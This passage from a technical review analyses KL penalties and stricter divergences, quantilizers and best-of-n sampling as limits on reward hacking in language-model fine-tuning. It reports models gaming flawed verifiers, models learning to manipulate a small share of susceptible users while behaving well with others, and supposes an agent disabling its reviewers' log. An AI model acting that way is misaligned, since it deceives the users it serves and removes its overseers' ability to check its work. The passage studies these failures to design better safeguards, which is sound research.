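| Adam, step size 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| SGD | about −0.08 | about +0.87 |

The average change was ambiguous at the original step size, but tripling the step size produced a large increase in all ten runs. At still larger step sizes, Adam amplified even wrong answers that were accepted on only one problem. At every step size where training converged, hacks accepted on many problems ended up more common than hacks accepted on few, which makes this the more robust finding.

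A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the starting hack fraction, whether training would have raised or lowered it. On one problem where wrong answers were accepted, raising β to 0.3 removed the entire 0.104 reduction in the hack fraction and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Part of that loss would occur even at the optimum, since a policy whose accepted answers are wrong 12.8 percent of the time can't be right more than about 87 percent of the time. The rest has to come from rejected answers, because a β of 0.3 multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by only 28. Where training would make a hack more common, the same pull should help. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty is worthwhile only if the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach.

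Some methods can still suppress bad outputs under a KL penalty, though. Zhao and colleagues repeated their small test on offensive words with a penalty weight of 10, and their method, RePULSe, still made those words rarer than a baseline that transforms the reward did at similar average return.

Fixing the verifier can help more than adjusting the penalty. Li and colleagues compared two corrections that removed equal numbers of verifier errors. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one problem each. Accuracy was 98.7 percent after the first correction and 90.9 percent after the second. The gap grew to 38 points at the larger step size. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the training metrics would not have revealed the difference.

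If large models behave similarly, developers should worry most about tactics that work on almost any question, such as flattering the reviewer. A false claim about a particular study helps with only a few questions. Shared parameters would then favor borderline behavior over some flagrant violations. This is a long extrapolation from a two-layer network whose wrong answers the researchers planted before training, and they haven't tested their account on a real language model.

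### Prompts outside the training set

A KL penalty normally measures divergence only on the training prompts, but behavior learned there can spread to other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, on examples of accepting harmful requests. The model's acceptance rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. When they added a system prompt with an instruction to refuse such requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2 percent, while the original model accepted none under the same instruction.

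The proposed explanation is a default persona that influences the model in every context. Across 120 fine-tuned models, a behavior tended to be more confined to its training context when the model's internal representation of that context was further from the default one. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Based on this account, Zhao, Wu and colleagues added a KL penalty designed to preserve a chosen reference persona. In reinforcement learning, it cut reward hacking from between 42 and 55 percent to at most 0.2 percent under every system prompt they evaluated, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. This is the largest reduction in misbehavior from any KL-based method discussed here. Because the penalty targets a persona rather than general closeness to an earlier model, the result doesn't test the standard penalty. It suggests that KL divergence can protect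 against hacking when developers choose carefully what the model must stay close to, which still requires them to know of a persona that behaves well.

Research on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, has found similar effects. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) calls KL regularization toward the reference a promising mitigation, citing Soligo and colleagues, who found that it suppresses the spread. They also found that a small amount of further training without the penalty lets the misalignment generalize. The models in this work were trained to imitate examples, with no reward to exploit, so the results don't show whether a penalty would withstand training that optimizes for high scores. This fragility matters with or without a reward,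 because companies often fine-tune a released model further, and the original developer can't make them keep the penalty.

### Harm to a small share of users

Average results can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with everyone else. This result is evidence about what user feedback rewards, not a comparison of penalty weights.

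Because the penalty averages over prompts, it would increase very little if a model began manipulating susceptible users much more often. If the rate rose from one in 1,000 conversations with these users to all of them, the average divergence would rise by only 0.14 nats. To detect this, a developer would have to measure divergence and behavior separately for different kinds of users, and may not know in advance which kinds matter.

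The simplified model reconciles this result with the one from the multiplication problems, where training suppressed hacks that worked on few prompts. In the model, the push depends on how the policy spreads the hack's probability across prompts, not on how many prompts the hack works on. A policy that manipulates everyone a little gets low scores from 98 percent of users, and those scores make manipulation less likely everywhere. Once the policy can tell which users are susceptible, it rarely tries manipulation on anyone else, so the other users' feedback does little to discourage it.

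## Whether another divergence would hold a better margin

Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference can produce rare outputs at very different rates. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. It can only return an output it has drawn, so its probability of returning a given output is at most n times that output's probability under the reference. With n = 1,000, a one-in-a-million output therefore makes up at most one in a thousand answers, however high its reward. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. By the event bound, another policy with a divergence of 5.9 nats could produce the same output in almost half of its answers.

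The table compares three policies that each use 5.9 nats. It assumes that rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The "top millionth" is the set of highest-scoring outputs that the reference produces once in a million samples.

| Policy | Gain in average reward | Answers from the top millionth |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible on the top millionth | 2.37σ | 48% |
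| Tilted policy | 3.44σ | 9.4% |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24σ | 0.1% |

Best-of-n achieves about 6 percent less gain than the tilted policy but produces the most extreme outputs 94 times less often. If the highest scores come from invented studies, that is a very good tradeoff.

### How closely best-of-n follows the optimum

No policy gains more reward at a given KL divergence than the tilted policy, and Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive its gain exactly. At the tilted policy, the log ratio of trained to reference probability is r/β − ln Z. Averaging it over the tilted policy's outputs gives KL(π∗‖π₀), and averaging its negative over the reference's outputs gives KL(π₀‖π∗). When one adds the two, ln Z cancels:

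E_π∗[r] − E_π₀[r] = β·[KL(π∗‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π∗)].

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*. For normally distributed rewards, this formula and the older one, in which reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence, are both exact. The new formula also covers rewards with other distributions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues overstate this result when they say it disproves the older view.

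They rewrote the gain as a covariance under the reference, the same form Cho and colleagues used for safety, so a developer can estimate the best possible trade-off from the reference's samples before any training. They did this with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarizing Reddit posts and with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr giving safe answers to harmful prompts. Best-of-n stayed on or near the optimal curve for every n they tried, up to 10,000. GRPO and PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, stayed well below it, even though the researchers picked the best run from a large search over settings.

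Their curve comes from 10,000 samples per prompt, which have only a 1 percent chance of including a given one-in-a-million output, so it provides little evidence about how much a policy could gain from the rarest outputs. The estimates also converge slowly when β is small, because a few high-scoring samples then dominate the averages. The result is encouraging for ordinary outputs, though. Best-of-n gained more reward relative to its KL divergence than the reinforcement learning runs did, and it also limits how much any output's probability can grow.

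### A cap on the largest ratio

Best-of-n keeps rare outputs rare because the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) can never exceed n. The logarithm of the largest ratio is called the *maximum divergence*.

The policy that earns the most reward under such a cap is a *quantilizer*. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximize a utility function that omits things their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her paper, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

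A quantilizer ranks outputs by reward, keeps the top fraction f by reference probability, and samples from those in the same proportions as the reference. Each output it keeps becomes 1/f times as likely as under the reference, and the rest get zero probability. No other policy can get a higher expected reward without making some output more than 1/f times as likely, because the best outputs are already at that limit and any probability taken from them would have to go to worse ones.

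Now let c(y) be a cost that the reward may ignore entirely but that is never negative. Writing Q for the quantilizer,

E_Q[c] = Σ_y Q(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ_y (π₀(y)/f)·c(y) = E_π₀[c]/f.

If the reference's answers do one cent of unnoticed harm on average, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent of them does at most one dollar on average. No policy can have a smaller guaranteed factor than the largest ratio of its probabilities to the reference's, since all the harm might come from the output with that ratio. The guarantee also holds when the harm is heavy-tailed, as long as its average under the reference is finite, so it covers the rare disasters for which a small KL divergence gives no guarantee.

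However, the factor has to apply to the whole sequence of decisions. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of ten decisions could multiply the average harm by 10¹⁰.

### Penalties that grow with the ratio

Chi-squared divergence, which Cho and colleagues used to bound changes in safety, lies between KL divergence and a strict cap. In terms of the ratio, it is

χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1.

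Chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself, not its logarithm, so it grows much faster than KL divergence when training makes a rare output common. If an event has probability q under the reference and p after training, the chi-squared divergence is at least (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 1 percent therefore requires a divergence of at least about 100, and raising it to one half requires at least about 250,000.

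The table below compares these limits by the largest gain in average reward a policy could still make when each limit is strict enough to guarantee the same margin. The gains are again for normally distributed rewards.

| Guarantee | KL limit | Chi-squared limit | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% output stays below 10% | 0.20σ | 0.23σ | 0.80σ |
| A 1-in-10,000 output stays below 1% | 0.27σ | 0.93σ | 2.67σ |
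| A one-in-a-million output stays below 1% | 0.41σ | 2.76σ | 3.96σ |

For flagrant violations, both alternatives are much better than KL. For borderline outputs that the reference already produces regularly, chi-squared divergence hardly helps, and even the cap improves the margin by less than one standard deviation. The comparison somewhat understates how well KL works in practice, because it covers what each limit guarantees, and an actual policy wouldn't normally use its whole budget on one kind of violation.

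Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a further reason to prefer chi-squared divergence. If a reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's outputs is ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error on another policy's outputs is at most ε·√(1 + χ²). So chi-squared divergence measures how far a developer can trust the reward model on the new policy, while KL divergence gives no comparable bound.

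χPO changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats β times the log of a ratio as an answer's reward, where the ratio is the answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. χPO adds the ratio itself to the log before multiplying by β, which amounts to penalizing KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. With rewards from 0 to R, the ratio can then reach at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone.

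At β = 0.1 and R = 1, the limit is a factor of 11 instead of 22,000. In the worst case from the argument for the penalty, where forbidden outputs earn 1 and everything else earns 0, a one-in-a-million violation rises to about 9 in a million, compared with 2 percent under the KL penalty alone. At β = 0.05, it rises to 18 in a million, compared with 99.8 percent. Common outputs remain much easier to change. If two answers each have probability one half and their rewards differ by 0.5, the better one reaches 96 percent at β = 0.1, compared with 99.3 percent under the KL penalty alone.

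Huang and colleagues also prove that with enough preference data, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, and it depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, not the worst-covered policy. It also contains a factor of at least exp(2R), which is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. The best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

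The more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes people's choices follow the true reward, apart from random noise. It therefore protects against errors caused by too little data. But if reviewers reliably prefer an answer that cites an invented study, the theorem's "true" reward is high for that answer, and the guarantee favors it.

### Rényi divergence and heavy tails

Both measures belong to one family. The *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1, is

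D_α(π‖π₀) = ln E_π[(π(y)/π₀(y))^(α−1)] / (α − 1).

It never decreases as α rises. It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the maximum divergence as α grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues derive the policy that earns the most reward under a limit on D_α. It gives each output a probability proportional to

π₀(y)·(r(y) − t)^(1/(α−1))

if the reward exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. At α = 2 the weight grows in proportion to the reward above the threshold. For very large α the weight is nearly flat, and the policy becomes a quantilizer. Unlike the tilted policy, all of these can remove low-scoring outputs completely.

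The policies in the heavy-tail theorem look quite different on these scales. The table uses the earlier example, in which the reference exceeds t with probability t⁻³ and the trained policy exceeds t with probability 10/t.

| Threshold t | KL | Rényi, α = 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 29.9 |

As the outputs become more extreme, the KL divergence approaches zero while the other two increase. Keeping either of those two small rules these policies out.

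Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on average reward for tails that fall roughly like exp(−t^θ). If C measures the scale of the reward's spread, the gain is at most

C·(2^(1/θ)·[D_α + K]^(1/θ) + 2),

where K depends on α and θ. The gain is therefore finite at any fixed budget, even for θ below 1, where a KL budget allows it to be infinite. The bound is loose, though. For θ = 1/2 and α = 2 it still allows a gain of at least 8.9C at zero divergence, where the two policies are identical and the real gain is zero. It also leaves out power laws such as t⁻³.

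Hölder's inequality fills part of that gap by bounding the average reward under a limit on D_α whenever the average of |r|^(α/(α−1)) under the reference is finite. For α = 2, the reward must have finite variance under the reference, as it does with the t⁻³ tail. With a t^(−1.5) tail, the bound requires α above 3. With a ratio cap, it requires only a finite average of |r|.

For best-of-n, the same paper bounds D_α by ln(n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1))/(α − 1). With n = 1,000, the bound is 6.2 at α = 2 and approaches 6.9 for large α, so best-of-n is nearly the same distance from the reference under every divergence in the family. The average reward of best-of-n grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ), which can still be a large increase. For example, if the reward of a reference output exceeds t with probability exp(−√t), the best of 1,000 outputs scores 58 on average, compared with 2 for a single output.

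### Whether a bounded proxy reward means better outputs

A finite proxy reward doesn't ensure that utility improves. The threshold model from Kwa and colleagues is a quantilizer, where f is the share of outputs that pass the threshold. Catastrophic Goodhart also occurs in this model when errors are heavy-tailed and independent, so the weakness isn't specific to KL divergence.

Their theorem takes the threshold to infinity, and the cap 1/f with it, but a fixed cap behaves differently. Suppose utility is normal with standard deviation 1, and the reward equals utility except in one output in a thousand, a hack, where a huge error unrelated to quality inflates the reward. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10 percent raises average utility by 1.74, and 1 percent of its answers are hacks. Keeping the top 1 percent raises average utility by 2.43, with hacks in 10 percent of answers. At 0.2 percent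 the gain falls to 1.68, and at 0.1 percent every answer is a hack and average utility does not improve. The tilted policy would produce only hacks at any β small compared with the error.

So a ratio cap avoids catastrophic Goodhart only while 1/f stays well below the rarity of the hacks. To set the cap, developers would need to know roughly how often the reference policy produces hacks. Without that knowledge, the cap could be on either side of the peak.

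A chi-squared penalty gives a sharper answer when it is strong. Subtract (β/2)·χ² from the average reward, and suppose β is at least the gap between the reference's average reward and its lowest reward. The optimum then multiplies each output's probability by

1 + (r(y) − E_π₀[r])/β,

and the average of any other quantity changes by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. If the error is independent of utility, this covariance is simply the variance of V, so utility improves by Var(V)/β however heavy the error's tail is, as long as its variance is finite. A KL penalty has no optimum at all in that case. Developers could also estimate the covariance of utility and reward from ordinary samples of the reference much more easily than its covariance with exp(r/β). If the covariance is negative, even this cautious policy makes things worse. With a smaller β, the policy starts dropping its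 lowest-scoring outputs, and the result again depends more on what the highest-scoring ones are like.

### Simulations with heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties in two sets of training runs. In one, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. They used a half-billion-parameter reward model for the proxy reward and a stronger reward model, not used in training, as a stand-in for true utility. They set β to 1, tried every whole-number order from 1 (the KL penalty) to 10, and evaluated each policy every ten steps on 128 held-out prompts.

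To make the tail heavy, they raised the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but enlarges the outliers. At a power of 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. If the original scores are normal, that power gives a tail with θ = 1/4.

With the KL penalty and transformed scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off. The researchers saw the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards instead of using the power transformation.

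The other set used the TOMPA attack, in which nonsense can earn high scores. The researchers trained on 5,000 prompts from real chats and compared the KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. Under KL, a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. Under both Rényi penalties, that score rose and then leveled off, and the upper tail of the attacked model's scores shrank, most at order 4.

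These results agree with the theory, but they don't show whether the higher orders trained the model in a better direction or only trained it less. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the same β = 1 gives a heavier penalty at higher orders. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have avoided the collapse within 1,500 steps. Plotting one reward against the other helps because it compares the stronger model's scores at equal proxy reward, but only over the range that both kinds of run reached. The researchers also built the tails in the first set themselves, and they didn't measure how often a rare forbidden output appeared in any of the runs, which is where a higher order should help most.

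### Measuring where an agent ends up

For agents that act over many steps, another option is to penalize differences in *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state of its environment. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that a KL penalty between action distributions can be ineffective and proposed this penalty instead.

Suppose an agent takes one unusual action that disables its reviewers' log and then works normally for 1,000 steps. Its average divergence per action is tiny, but it spends nearly all its time in a state that the reference policy almost never visits. The silent teacher's divergence stayed low in a similar way, because the reference policy predicted more silence once silence had begun.

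Penalizing divergence between occupancy measures has an advantage over penalties that average across steps. KL divergence over the whole episode is already at least as large as KL divergence between occupancy measures, because looking at one random moment of an episode discards information. For a model that writes a single answer, the finished text is the final state, so switching to occupancy measures changes little. Kwa and colleagues say their heavy-tail result also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures. An occupancy-based penalty therefore needs a stricter divergence than KL to help against rare, extreme outcomes.

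### What a stricter measure costs

A ratio cap limits harmless changes as much as harmful ones. A cap of 10,000 limits the KL divergence of a whole answer to 9.2 nats, or 0.018 nats per token over 500 tokens. Changing the tone of every sentence could easily exceed that. Chi-squared penalties have the same problem, because the average ratio is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. A policy that drifts by 20 nats over a long answer has an average ratio of at least 485 million, even if only its style changes. Applying the cap to each token would allow more change but lose the guarantee, since doubling the probability of each of 500 tokens multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 10¹⁵⁰.

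The stricter measures are also harder to estimate. Suppose a policy raises an output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. This output adds about 0.007 to the KL divergence and about 1 to the chi-squared divergence. A batch of 128 samples has an 88 percent chance of not including it, and if it appears once, the estimate of chi-squared divergence jumps by nearly 8. Gradients computed from such estimates would be very noisy. Samples can't establish the maximum divergence at all, because the output with the largest probability ratio may never appear in them.

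Best-of-n avoids the estimation problem by construction, but it has to generate 1,000 answers for every one it returns. Training a model to imitate the selected answers would avoid generating the extra ones, but the cap would then hold only as far as the imitation was accurate. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

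All these measures still define normal behavior only by the reference. If the reference flatters in one answer out of a thousand, a cap of 1,000 on the probability ratio allows the tuned model to flatter in every answer. At the optimum under chi-squared or Rényi divergence, outputs with equal reward keep the same odds relative to each other as they had under the reference, as they do under KL. Audits or some other source of information are therefore still needed to separate approved answers that mislead from those that don't.

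A cap also doesn't fix a reference that models its demonstrators poorly. The proof about programs that wait for something new bounds the largest ratio as well as the average, so a cap of 10,000 fully permits the near-optimal policy if describing it takes at most 13 extra bits. For longer descriptions, a cap has one advantage over any penalty with a fixed β, because an agent can't offset the cap by collecting reward for more steps. If the reference were the pessimistic imitator and its guarantee held, the cap would prevent any action from becoming more than 10,000 times as likely as it was for the demonstrators.
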